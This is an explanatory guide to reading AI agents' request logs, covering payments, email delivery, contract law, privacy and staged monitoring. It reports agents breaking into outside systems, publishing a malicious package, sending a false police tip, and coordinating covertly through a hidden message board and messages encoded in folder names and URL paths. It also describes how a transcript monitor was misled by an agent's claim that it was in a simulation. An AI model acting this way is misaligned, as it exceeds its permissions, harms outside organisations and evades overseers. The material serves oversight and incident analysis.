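Even the first stage needs checking, because many proxies also log the requests they block. Evidence of a later stage usually proves the earlier ones. If the supplier replies "Thanks, see you Monday", the email arrived, and nobody needs to search the mail logs. Some requests skip stages. A card payment can go through without anyone reading it, and a supplier's ordering software could act on request A before anyone opens it.

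At the last stage, the interpreter also has to ask whether the email caused the work. Suppose the supplier started on Monday, but a manager at the client had phoned on Friday to accept the same price. The supplier might have started without the email. A work order that quotes the email would suggest that the email prompted the work, while a note of the phone call would suggest that the call did. If the supplier can't say which one mattered, the interpreter should report that work began after the email and that the call may have been enough on its own.

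### What a status code proves

Code 200 means that the request succeeded, but the HTTP standard leaves it to each service to define success. Code 202, which the mail service returned for the email to the builder, is a weaker assurance. *2××*, a reference page that reproduces the standard's definition, calls it "intentionally noncommittal" because the server may never carry out the request. HTTP also has no way to send a second status code once the work is finished. The final outcome has to come from somewhere else, such as a status page that the agent checks later or a message from the service to one of the company's servers, and an egress log may not include either.

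An agent that tries to undo something by deleting it may get a success response before the deletion has happened. Under a 2014 version of the HTTP standard, quoted in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2015), servers should answer a successful delete request with 202 if the deletion will probably succeed but hasn't happened yet, and with 200 or 204 if it has. An agent that uploaded a private file, asked the host to delete it and got a 202 may therefore report the file as gone while strangers can still open it.

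Like the hotel's booking form in the earlier example, many services return 200 even when they refuse a request. Slack normally puts its real answer in the body, so request B could have produced either of these invented responses:

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
{"ok": true, "channel": "C7Q2M4K9X", "ts": "1772529247.000200"}

HTTP/1.1 200 OK
{"ok": false, "error": "not_in_channel"}
```

In the first case, "All clear, go ahead." appeared in the channel, and the "ts" number identifies the post. In the second, Slack posted nothing, so Omar had no message to misread. A one-line access log would show the same entry for both. GraphQL services can also return results and errors in a single response, for instance when an agent asks for two calendar changes and only one succeeds. A bulk email service may accept 90 addresses and reject ten. Counting the 200s in a log gives the number of requests that were answered,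 including some that failed.

A missing response is harder to interpret than a refusal. If the agent's software waits 30 seconds for an answer and gives up, the request may have been lost on the way. The service may also have refused the request or carried it out, and then failed to get its answer back. A 504 code from a proxy is compatible with all three, because it means only that the proxy received no timely answer from the server. The outcome after a timeout is therefore unknown from the log alone, though people tend to read "error" as "it didn't happen". To find out what happened, the interpreter has to look in the service's own records.

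### What mail servers report

Mail servers have their own reply codes. When Gmail passes on request A's email, a 250 reply to the "RCPT TO" line means that the supplier's server will accept mail for that address. A second 250, after the email is sent, means that the server has accepted it and must either deliver it or report the failure. A code that starts with 5 is a permanent refusal, for example because the address doesn't exist, and one that starts with 4 means the sender should try again later.

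Neither 250 proves that the email reached a mailbox. The receiving server may pass it to another server inside the supplier's company and only then discover a problem. It reports the failure in a new email, usually called a bounce:

```
09:14:09  to sales@supplier.example     250 OK, queued as 7F3A
09:51:30  from supplier.example         delivery failed: mailbox full
```

Both entries are invented, and the company's egress log would probably contain neither. The 250 replies pass between Gmail's servers and the supplier's, and the bounce arrives as incoming mail. The proxy would record the bounce only if the agent later downloaded its mailbox. A bounce can also arrive much later than this one, because servers commonly keep retrying for several days after a temporary fault. Finding no bounce an hour after the agent sent the email is therefore only weak evidence that it was delivered.

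The absence of a bounce message after several days is better evidence of delivery, but still weak. A receiving server can accept an email with a 250 reply and then file it as spam without notifying the sender, as happened to the false police tip discussed in a later section. Some organisations also suppress bounces, because spammers use them to find out which addresses exist. To be sure that request A's email reached the sales team, somebody has to ask the supplier.

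### Request C from hold to bank account

A card payment leaves better records than an email, because several companies need to agree on where the money is. The records are in different places, though, and each covers only part of the payment.

| Stage | What happens to the $48,500 | Record that proves it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The card's issuer reserves it | The PaymentIntent at Stripe, with the status "requires_capture"; the issuer's approval |
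| Capture | The business claims it | The same PaymentIntent, now "succeeded", with the amount received |
| Settlement | It reaches the business, less fees | Stripe's balance and payout records; the business's bank statement |
| Refund | The business gives it back | A separate refund record; the cardholder's statement |
| Dispute | The cardholder asks the issuer to take it back | A dispute record; the issuer's decision |

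Request C covers only the first stage. If the issuer agrees, Stripe's response has the code 200 and the status "requires_capture". If the issuer wants the cardholder to confirm the payment first, perhaps in a banking app, the code can still be 200, but the status is "requires_action" and the issuer hasn't reserved any money yet. If the issuer declines, Stripe returns an error. A successful hold has a real effect even though no money has moved, because the cardholder has $48,500 less to spend.

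The business then has a limited time to capture the money, typically about seven days for an online card payment. It can capture less than it reserved. If the final bill is $45,000, it captures that amount and the remaining $3,500 goes back to the cardholder's available credit. An employee may capture the payment in Stripe's dashboard, and that request may not pass through the proxy that logs the agent's traffic. An egress log with no capture request is therefore poor evidence that nobody took the money, and the interpreter should look up the PaymentIntent.

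A settled payment is hard to recognise on a bank statement. If Stripe charges 2.9% plus 30 cents, it keeps $1,406.80 of a $48,500 payment and passes on $47,093.20. It usually combines that sum with the day's other payments, so no line on the statement will match request C. Stripe's payout report lists the payments in each deposit.

A statement about who has the money needs a date, because refunds and disputes can move the money after a payment succeeds. Someone who checks only the original payment can miss a refund, since Stripe stores the refund as a separate record and the PaymentIntent keeps the status "succeeded" even after all the money has gone back. The refund can also fail later, for example if the cardholder has closed the account. A dispute can begin months after the payment, since card networks commonly give cardholders around 120 days. Stripe takes the disputed amount from the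 business while the issuer decides, and returns it if the business wins.

### Two log lines, one payment

Software often repeats a request that has timed out, which is risky with a payment because the first attempt may have worked. Stripe lets the client attach an idempotency key, a label that marks two requests as attempts at the same operation. Stripe saves its response to the first request with that key. When the second request arrives, Stripe returns the saved response instead of creating another payment.

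The two invented pairs of entries below show an agent that sends request C, waits 30 seconds and tries again:

```
WITH A KEY
10:02:11  POST /v1/payment_intents  key order-881   no response
10:02:41  POST /v1/payment_intents  key order-881   200  pi_51A

WITHOUT A KEY
10:02:11  POST /v1/payment_intents  no key          no response
10:02:41  POST /v1/payment_intents  no key          200  pi_73B
```

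In the upper pair, Stripe has one PaymentIntent, pi_51A, whichever of the two requests created it. In the lower pair, the number of PaymentIntents depends on what happened to the request at 10:02:11. If it never arrived, pi_73B is the only one. If it arrived and only the response was lost, Stripe has also created a PaymentIntent whose identifier is not in the log, and the cardholder has $97,000 on hold instead of $48,500. Only Stripe's list of payments for that card can show which happened.

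An idempotency key prevents a duplicate payment only if both attempts use it. Stripe's programming libraries can create a key automatically and reuse it when they retry. But if the library gives up and reports an error to the model, the model may call the payment tool again, and the tool will probably create a new key. Stripe may also discard keys once they are 24 hours old, so a late retry can create a second payment even with the original key. Since the key is in a header, someone with only an access log can't tell whether two requests used the same one.

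Emails can also be duplicated, and many mail services offer no such key. A second copy of request A would probably do no harm, because the supplier would recognise it as the same acceptance, but a duplicate order for 40 windows could result in 80.

### When software can bind the company behind it

Whether request A commits the company to pay $48,500 depends on contract law, so the answer can't be looked up in a database. In most places, contract law already accepts that software can make a contract.

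In the United States, the main text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for the states. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. The version in force in Massachusetts, set out in the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, allows two parties' "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. It also allows a program and a person to form one. The Act treats an electronic agent as a tool and attributes its acts to whoever uses it. A contract therefore can't be challenged merely because no human was involved, but ordinary contract law still governs other questions, including whether there was an offer to accept.

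The international counterpart is the *Model Law on Automated Contracting*. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted it in July 2024 for international contracts, including those made with AI (UN Information Service, 2024). It is a template, so it has no force until a country enacts it. A 2005 convention already recognised automated offers and acceptances, according to an earlier United Nations paper.

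UNCITRAL's Model Law covers systems that behave unpredictably, which would include a language model. The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding who an automated message is attributed to. Without one, the law attributes the message to the person who uses the system to send such messages. That person can't avoid attribution on the ground alone that the outcome was unexpected.

Both texts leave open what the message promised. Courts in the United States and many other countries generally decide this by asking how a reasonable person in the recipient's position would have understood it. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man signed a paper selling his farm for $50,000 and later said he had been joking. Virginia's highest court enforced the sale because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. The rule protects people who can't know what the other party privately intended, and a supplier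 can't read an agent's transcript either. So an instruction in the transcript such as "discuss prices but don't accept them" may not help the company if the supplier had no way of knowing about it.

The Model Law limits this protection in an optional article for countries that want a specific rule on unexpected automated actions. Under the article, the other party can't rely on an automated action if the company behind the system couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the company didn't expect it. If the supplier had quoted $48,500 and the agent had accepted "$485,000", the article would probably stop the supplier from relying on that acceptance.

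What a party knew is harder to establish when both sides use software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades the next day and argued that they rested on a mistake. The majority asked what the programmer on the winning side had known, and rejected the argument because he hadn't foreseen that others would trade under such a mistake. This test suits a program with fixed rules but may work less well for a language model, whose developers don't write its offers and know nothing about the deal.

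### Whether request A was an acceptance

If the supplier's offer of $48,500 was still open, request A very probably formed a contract. The email came from the company's address, used the word "accept" and named the price and the day. A reasonable supplier would take that as a yes, and a contract could form even if nobody at the company had read the email first.

If the company had forbidden the agent to accept prices, it would have a complaint against whoever set up the agent, but probably not against the supplier. Under the Model Law's optional article, the company would have to show that it couldn't reasonably have expected the acceptance and that the supplier should have known this. The first is difficult to show for a company that gave an agent access to its mailbox and asked it to negotiate. If an earlier email had told the supplier "our assistant can't agree prices", the company probably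 would have a complaint against the supplier.

Delivery evidence can also help establish whether an acceptance was legally received. Under the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, a message generally counts as received once it enters a system that the recipient uses for such messages and can retrieve them from, even if nobody is aware of it. An acceptance in the supplier's spam folder may therefore count as received, but one that bounced before reaching the supplier's system would not. The Act also provides that an automatic acknowledgement proves receipt but doesn't by itself prove that the content arrived unchanged. Legal systems differ on whether an acceptance takes effect when it is sent or when it arrives, so a lawyer will want both times.

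An interpreter who isn't a lawyer should record facts that a lawyer can work from, and should not write "the company is bound". They can report that the supplier's offer of 2 March gave no expiry date, that the agent's email accepted it on 3 March, that the supplier confirmed receipt at 11:20, and that nobody had told the supplier about limits on the agent's authority.

### An attempt to obtain money

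The word "failed" can leave much open about what a request caused. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which the company's Mythos 5 model had open internet access by mistake. The model was trying to get a phone number to register an account. According to Anthropic, it tried several ways of getting money for one, and all of them failed. It then found a free way to register.

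Anthropic learned of this only in late July 2026, when it reviewed the transcripts of 141,006 test runs. In a later assessment, Anthropic repeated that the attempts had failed and described them as brief. It also withdrew its July claim that the model believed it was in a simulation, which it now thinks was too strong to base only on what the model wrote.

Anthropic didn't explain in its summaries at which stage the attempts failed, and Representative Casar (2026) listed how close the model came among the questions the company had not fully answered. An attempt can fail because the agent gives up before sending a request, because a payment service refuses it, or because no answer arrives. Only the last would leave doubt about whether money moved. Anthropic has published the transcript of this run, which can show what responses the model received, but ruling out a charge or a hold after a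 missing response would require the payment service's records. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents. Its November 2026 report on Anthropic covered a different subject (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

An interpreter who followed only the requests for money would have reported a harmless failure and missed a more consequential part of the run. After those attempts failed, the model published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it during the hour or so before the registry removed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that examine new packages. The model hadn't chosen these systems, and the registry's response to the upload couldn't have listed them because they installed the package afterwards.

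### The order of checks

The interpreter should check the response body first, because it is usually already in the log and may be enough to settle the question. If Slack returned "not_in_channel", nothing was posted, so there are no readers to ask about it. The interpreter should also copy any identifier in the response, such as "pi_51A", because it makes the next check much faster.

The interpreter should next check the system of record, such as the payment company's records for a payment or the mail service's delivery log for an email. The interpreter should search by card or recipient and by time as well as by identifier, because a request that timed out leaves no identifier. The search should also cover the days after the request, when refunds and bounces appear.

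The next step is to ask the supplier whether the email arrived, how they understood it and what they did about it. An open question such as "What did you do after Tuesday's email?" is better than "Did you order materials because of our acceptance?", which may prompt the supplier to treat a doubtful email as a firm acceptance. If the facts could lead to a legal claim, the company's lawyer should see the question before it goes out.

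Finally, the interpreter works out whether somebody can reverse the effect, and by when.

| Effect | How to reverse it | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Request A formed a contract | Ask the supplier to agree to cancel | Best before the supplier buys materials or turns away other work |
| Omar read request B as permission | Phone him, then correct the post | Until the truck moves |
| Request C placed a hold | Cancel the PaymentIntent | Until capture; otherwise the hold usually lapses after about a week |
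| The business captured the money | Refund it | Depends on the payment method; Stripe normally keeps its original fee |

Reversal comes last because undoing the wrong action also does harm. If an interpreter sees the two requests without a key, assumes a duplicate and cancels pi_73B, the business may lose the only hold it had. The interpreter still needs to check the time limits at the start of the inquiry, because a phone call to Omar can't wait for a search of Slack's records, and a hold placed on 3 March may have lapsed by the 10th.

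## Which people can interpret the record

Nobody at the company that sent request A can answer every question about it, so the company has to divide the interpretation among several people. Most of them will have some reason to prefer one answer to another.

### Five people and one email

| Person | Can establish | Cannot establish | Interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network analyst | When the request left, what it contained, and whether the log has gaps | What the agent had permission to do | May have set up the logging and be slow to admit its gaps |
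| Mail administrator | Whether the supplier's server took the email; who was on an internal list | Who read the email, or what it promised | May get the blame for a lost or misdirected email |
| Owner of the agent's task | The instructions, the limits, and earlier dealings with the supplier | What the agent actually sent | May have given a vague instruction |
| Lawyer or accountant | Whether the facts amount to a contract; how to enter the $48,500 in the accounts | Whether the facts are right | Usually works for the company |
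| Supplier | How its staff understood the email and what they did next | What the agent's instructions were | May want the contract, or want to escape it |

For request C, the administrator would be whoever can log in to the company's Stripe account. The specialist would probably be an accountant, who could explain that a hold on a card isn't income yet.

Sometimes the right administrator works for another company, such as the supplier, and may have no duty to answer.

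The manager who owns the task may be the only person at the company who remembers the phone calls with the supplier, but a bad answer would also embarrass the manager most. A manager who told the agent to "get this settled by Friday" may later remember asking only for a draft. The analyst should take the instruction from the transcript and rely on the manager's memory only for what nobody wrote down.

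The overseer needs to know which facts the lawyer worked from, and whether the lawyer is predicting what a court would decide or setting out what the company would argue.

The supplier's account needs similar care, because the supplier may call the email too vague to rely on if it has found a better-paying customer, or a firm order if it has no other work. A work order written on the day the email arrived is better evidence than either statement.

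Recipients may also not have noticed anything. When Anthropic contacted the organisations that its models had broken into during misconfigured tests, the two it could reach had not detected the activity.

Recipients can still hold records that nobody else has. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the same account in its own investigation. The companies needed records from both sides to establish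 that they were probably investigating the same incident.

### The warning signs at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had twice seen signs of what its agents were doing before the break-in. Representative Casar wrote in his letter to Anthropic of 2 September 2026 that an OpenAI team had observed the agents' unauthorised communication in late May, but that "its significance was not escalated". OpenAI's report confirms the observation but is vaguer about what happened next.

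The agents communicated by saving notes in Artifactory, a service that OpenAI ran to supply them with software packages. On 12 May, one agent that couldn't find a file it needed left a note asking other agents to upload it. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. OpenAI doesn't name the team or say whom the team told.

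On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to find which accept connections. Responders traced it to agents that were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the test could continue.

Eight days later, OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents' heavy use of Artifactory crashed it. The responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access, so they revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. The rebuild erased the message board as a side effect. OpenAI wrote that the board's existence and the significance of the messages "were not apparent to leaders" responsible for the response. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, the agents had a new board on 8 July, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

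"Not escalated" is therefore Casar's interpretation of the report. It's reasonable, but OpenAI's account would also fit a warning that went to the wrong person or to someone who didn't understand it. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it was still reviewing how its staff had handled the early signs.

The May observation may have been hard to interpret because an agent asking for a missing file looks harmless. OpenAI also trains some agents to work together through an official tool, so a message between agents isn't by itself evidence of a problem. This note mattered because the agent that wrote it was supposed to be working alone, and someone who knew that training run's settings could have pointed this out. A security analyst could recognise a port sweep but might not know whether the agents were allowed to talk to each other. OpenAI wrote that such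 behaviour may not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident and can take several specialist teams to recognise.

Better logging alone might not have helped. On the new board, the agents wrote their messages in folder names. OpenAI gives a made-up example of a similar trick, a web address whose path decodes to "agent-07: answer(Q12)=42; need answer(Q19)=?" Even the one-line log of a decrypting proxy would contain that entire message, but someone would have to suspect that the path held a message before trying to decode it.

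Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is right that the signs were there, but they would have been less obvious to the staff on call in June, who didn't know a break-in would follow. OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some of the signs could have led to an earlier response. It is now writing a protocol that lists the behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. The protocol will also specify which teams must take part and who can pause a system or notify an outside party.

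### Who was reading Anthropic's logs

Casar's September letter also asked Anthropic whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic during its misconfigured tests, whether anyone had collected network logs, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. He presented this as a question he had first asked in August and Anthropic had failed to answer. But question 4 of the August letter, signed by 22 members of Congress, asked whether anyone had warned the company of the risk (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). The letter's closest question about logs was about logging and monitoring at Irregular, the company that built and ran the test environments.

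Casar set a deadline of 15 September. Two posts that Anthropic published before his letter answer part of the question. On 30 July, Anthropic wrote that it and Irregular could have reviewed "network logs more thoroughly", which suggests that logs existed and somebody may have looked at some of them. It also wrote that neither company had known about the open internet connection until late July. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic explained that it had monitored some high-risk tests live but had generally run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Neither post names a person or team responsible for reading the network logs.

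Having two companies involved may have made this worse. Anthropic blames the open connection on a misunderstanding with Irregular, and each company could easily have assumed that the other was watching the traffic. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that the internet access was unintentional and describes the company's audit as still under way. According to CyberScoop, Irregular had tested unreleased models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a gap in its monitoring could affect more than one customer. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to monitor each model's network activity continuously. The monitor has to be configured with the systems in scope for the test, and it must alert a person and end the test if the model goes beyond them.

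Reviewers can still be wrong. Anthropic's August post also describes human reviewers who mistook automated warnings about flawed training tasks for false alarms, which left some of those tasks in use for longer. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning. A smaller organisation could take the simpler step of having reviewers write down why they dismissed each warning, so that a colleague can check the reason when a similar one appears.

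An organisation may even have a reason to leave its logs unread. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that duties to report serious AI incidents in Europe start when a company knows about one. A company that doesn't read its logs may never learn of an incident, so a reporting rule will work poorly unless another rule requires somebody to read them.

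### The developer or an outsider

People disagree about who should interpret the record when the overseer is outside the company, such as a regulator or a member of Congress. The developer has the transcripts, knows how it set up the task and can run the model again. After the July incidents, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript of its attack and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real had little effect on the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An outsider with only the network log could not have run this experiment.

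The objection to relying on the developer's interpretation is that the developer has a stake in the result. In its July post, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the test's set-up was more at fault than the models' behaviour. In August, the members of Congress objected that this claim seemed to be based only on what the models had written about their own beliefs. They found this weakness without seeing the logs, by asking what evidence supported the claim. Anthropic later conceded the point and now describes the behaviour as misaligned.

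Anthropic attributes the mistake to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly, and it published the correction itself. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, TheZvi relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin that the company had used the same argument in a letter to Congress before backing away from it. Either haste or self-interest could have produced the error, and an outside overseer can't easily tell which did.

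Outside reviewers are more independent, but they usually depend on the developer for access. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the break-in but neither of the earlier occasions when OpenAI's staff saw the message board, so the review did not check how the company had handled those warnings. OpenAI also had CrowdStrike, a security company, validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers. In the United States, a company can sometimes keep such work confidential under legal privilege.

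Anthropic gave METR wider access. Their agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, lets employees share confidential information, and runs for eight weeks with an option to extend. Before METR had published anything, Anthropic's staff were collecting transcripts for it when they found a set that the July review had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

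Casar wants Anthropic and OpenAI to publish their logs, and complained in a parallel letter to OpenAI that it had not released its logs either (Casar, 2026). Publishing them would let anyone check the companies' accounts of what happened. But the logs could contain working credentials and other organisations' data, and Anthropic says it has held back most of its transcripts to protect the organisations affected.

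It would be sensible for the developer to decode the records and explain the task, and for an outsider to choose the period to examine and write the conclusions. Affected organisations could then check the statements about their own systems. The same division works inside a company. For request A, the manager who assigned the agent's task should explain the background, but someone outside the manager's team should write the account for the overseer.

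### Reading other people's correspondence

A full log can expose not only outsiders, such as the supplier's staff, but also an employee whose mailbox the agent uses. An investigator may come across messages about that employee's health or family.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation to have a legal basis for handling personal data, such as a legitimate interest that the affected people's rights don't outweigh. The organisation must use the data only for purposes compatible with the one it was collected for, limit it to what it needs, and normally tell people what it is doing. An inquiry into a disputed contract could meet these conditions, but reading what the sales team writes out of general curiosity would not.

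In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had read messages that an engineer sent from an account he had created to answer customers, including some to his fiancée and his brother. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romania had failed to protect his privacy, partly because Romanian courts hadn't established whether the company had warned him that it might read the content. The European Court considered reading messages more intrusive than recording that somebody sent them, and required a stronger reason for it, so an access log is easier to justify than full-body capture.

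US federal wiretap law generally allows interception if one party to a communication has consented. Some states, including California, require everyone's consent for confidential communications. An employee's agreement to monitoring may therefore not cover a supplier's replies, and a lawyer should check this before the organisation starts storing full message bodies.

One way to limit access is to choose an interpreter who could already read the messages. The manager who has been negotiating with the supplier can read the thread without exposing it to anyone new. An administrator can answer a narrow question, such as whether the message with a certain identifier reached the supplier's server, without opening the mailbox. The analyst can work from access-log lines and open a message body only when a second person approves, while the system records each body the analyst opens.

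Some services restrict access by not keeping the content. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Zero retention generally means the provider doesn't store customers' prompts or the model's answers. This protects the people mentioned in them, but an investigator checking a doubtful automated warning may have to rely on whatever the customer kept.

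Tight limits on what an analyst can read can also hide the meaning of a message. In AISI's test, the comment from a second account looked like an independent opinion until someone connected it with messages from the first account. An analyst allowed to read only one account's messages could have missed the deception. It seems better to start with narrow access and let the analyst request more records, giving a reason each time, than to fix the limit in advance.

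### Handing request A from one person to the next

Suppose the agent sent request A on Tuesday morning and a rule flagged it at 2 p.m. because it contained the word "accept" and an amount over $10,000. The company could then proceed like this:

| When | Who | What they do | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 2:00 | Network analyst | Decodes and saves the request; looks for related ones | The text, the recipients and Gmail's response |
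| 2:30 | Owner of the task | Compares the email with the instructions and the latest offer | "The agent could discuss prices but not accept them" |
| 3:00 | Overseer | Decides whether to pause the agent and who may contact the supplier | A pause and a deadline for the account |
| By 5:00 | Mail administrator | Checks for delivery, bounces and forwarding | The time the supplier's server took the email |
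| By 5:00 | Lawyer | Reads the thread and reviews the question for the supplier | A provisional opinion and the facts it depends on |
| Wednesday morning | Supplier, through its usual contact | Explains how its staff understood the email and what they have done | Its answer and any work order |
| Wednesday afternoon | Overseer | Reads the account and decides whether to keep the deal | A decision |

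The overseer comes in after an hour, when most of the questions are still open. By then the analyst knows that the email promised money and that the agent had no permission to promise it. Those facts justify a pause, and someone with authority has to decide how to approach the supplier. If the manager had said the agent had permission, the analyst could have closed the inquiry with a short note.

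One person has to be responsible for the inquiry throughout, and here that could be the analyst. Otherwise each person might answer their own part and assume that somebody else was combining the answers. Each person's statement should also reach the overseer under that person's name. Then, if the lawyer's opinion depends on the manager's statement that the offer was still open, and the offer turns out to have expired, the overseer can see that the opinion no longer holds.

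### Cases that cannot wait

Some actions can't wait until someone has worked out what a message meant. If an agent has posted a password, an administrator should replace it without waiting to find out whether anybody saw it. If an agent is still running and nobody can explain what it is doing, someone should pause it.

OpenAI has turned the last of these into a rule. Its monitoring system aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the staff can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under this rule, the staff on call in June, who let the test run because they saw no need to stop it, would have needed a positive reason to let it continue. The rule will cause some unnecessary pauses, which disrupt little in an internal test but would be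 more disruptive for an agent that handles customers' orders.

Anthropic's response in July also shows that a company can act before it has finished interpreting the record. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found transcripts suggesting that models had reached the internet. It identified three incidents the next day and notified its testing partner and the affected organisations on 27 July. Its explanation of the models' behaviour later needed correcting, but the decision to stop the tests had not depended on it.

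The people affected may also need to act before the inquiry ends, such as by replacing a password or calling off a delivery. Philadelphia's police received a false tip from one of Anthropic's models and called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. On 9 October 2026, US officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties of such incidents. A company can send a short early notice telling the recipient that an automated agent sent the message, that the company is investigating, and that nobody should act on the message in the meantime.

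## Using AI models to interpret records at scale

Several people spend a day investigating request A. A company whose agents make 100,000 requests a day can investigate only a handful of them this thoroughly, so it needs some way to choose which records people will read. AI developers, which have enormous numbers of records, use their own models for much of this work.

### Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts

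Anthropic's July 2026 review of about 141,000 transcripts used an agentic search, in which AI agents decide where to look, and missed the fourth incident. In its September assessment, Anthropic describes a second search of about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, as well as training runs, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and the logs of subagents, which are agents that other agents start.

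The scan first selected transcripts that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public network addresses. Claude then read the 9.2 million selected transcripts, which were 1.9% of the total. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

A person who spent one minute reading each of the 9.2 million transcripts would need about 153,000 hours, or 77 years of full-time work. A minute is also far too short for the transcripts that matter most. The run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package contained 1,881 actions, which would take more than five hours to read at ten seconds each.

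The scan found the four known incidents, which is encouraging but limited evidence that it would find unknown ones. A scan that caught only half of such incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four. Anthropic also knew about all four before it started the larger scan, so it could look for similar cases.

A finding of "no others of similar or greater severity" also leaves open whether the scan found every unwanted request. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that on 28 September, after publishing the scan's results, Anthropic discovered the false tip to Philadelphia's police. Anthropic considers that case much less serious, and it is unclear whether the scan included the transcript. Even if it did, signs of internet access would not have made the transcript stand out, because the agent's task was to work on real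 web pages.

Claude also had more information than a request log would provide. A log of the Mythos 5 run might show the upload to the package registry, but not that the operators had told the agent it was in a simulation with no internet access. A model that reads only request logs should therefore answer "can't tell" much more often.

### What each stage can lose

A company could review its agents' requests in stages, with cheap methods first and people last. The numbers in this example are invented:

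| Stage | Requests left per day | What it can wrongly discard |
|---|---|---|
| Capture at the network exit | 100,000 | Requests that an outside provider's servers sent |
| A fixed filter keeps requests that send, publish, submit or pay | 4,000 | Acts at addresses that nobody put on the list |
| A model reads each request with its thread | 120 | A harmful message with a convincing excuse; a message that matters only in combination with others |
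| A second model reads what the first one flagged | 30 | Real problems that look like the first model's usual false alarms |
| People read the rest | 30, plus a sample of 50 discarded requests | Details that the model's summary left out |

Mistakes by the filter are particularly serious because the requests it discards never reach a later stage. They are also the easiest to prevent, since a fixed filter gives the same result for the same input and an engineer can test it with known messages. The filter should work on decoded payloads, since a text search misses encoded words.

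The second model is there because harmful messages are rare. Suppose one message in 10,000 is harmful, and a model catches 95% of harmful messages but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Among a million messages, it would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones but also flag 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. If a second model checked the flagged messages with the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would pass on about 90 harmful messages and 100 harmless ones, which people could read in a few days.

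The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the two models make errors independently. If the second model comes from the same developer and gets the same instructions, it may well make the same mistakes as the first. In the worst case, it would confirm every false alarm, and people would still have about 10,000 messages to read. A company can reduce this risk by using a model from another developer or by giving the second model different evidence, such as the service's responses.

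### Whether the reader should see the agent's reasoning

Anthropic tested whether its monitoring would have caught three of the incidents. One of the systems it tested was an offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the event. This monitor consisted of Claude Opus 4.8 with written instructions, followed by a second filter, and was meant mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage.

The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's 1,881 actions, or about 19. The agent had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to judge that nothing forbidden was happening. Anthropic concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the incident. A few scattered flags in such a long run may be hard to distinguish from false alarms. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged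 about 50% of the actions.

By contrast, the monitor would have flagged the run in which the internal research model broke into another organisation's system, but probably only because the model noticed the harm it was doing and wrote about it in its reasoning. The monitor did not flag the tool calls or their results. Anthropic suggests that it may be hard to tell from these alone that the model had harmed anyone.

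A monitor would therefore probably have missed the first incident if it always saw the reasoning, and the second if it never did. As with a human interpreter, it seems best to have the monitor judge the actions and record its verdict before it sees the reasoning. The reasoning could then raise the level of concern, but only evidence from outside the agent, such as the configuration of the test environment, could lower it. This requires more reading and produces more false alarms, but it would have caught both incidents.

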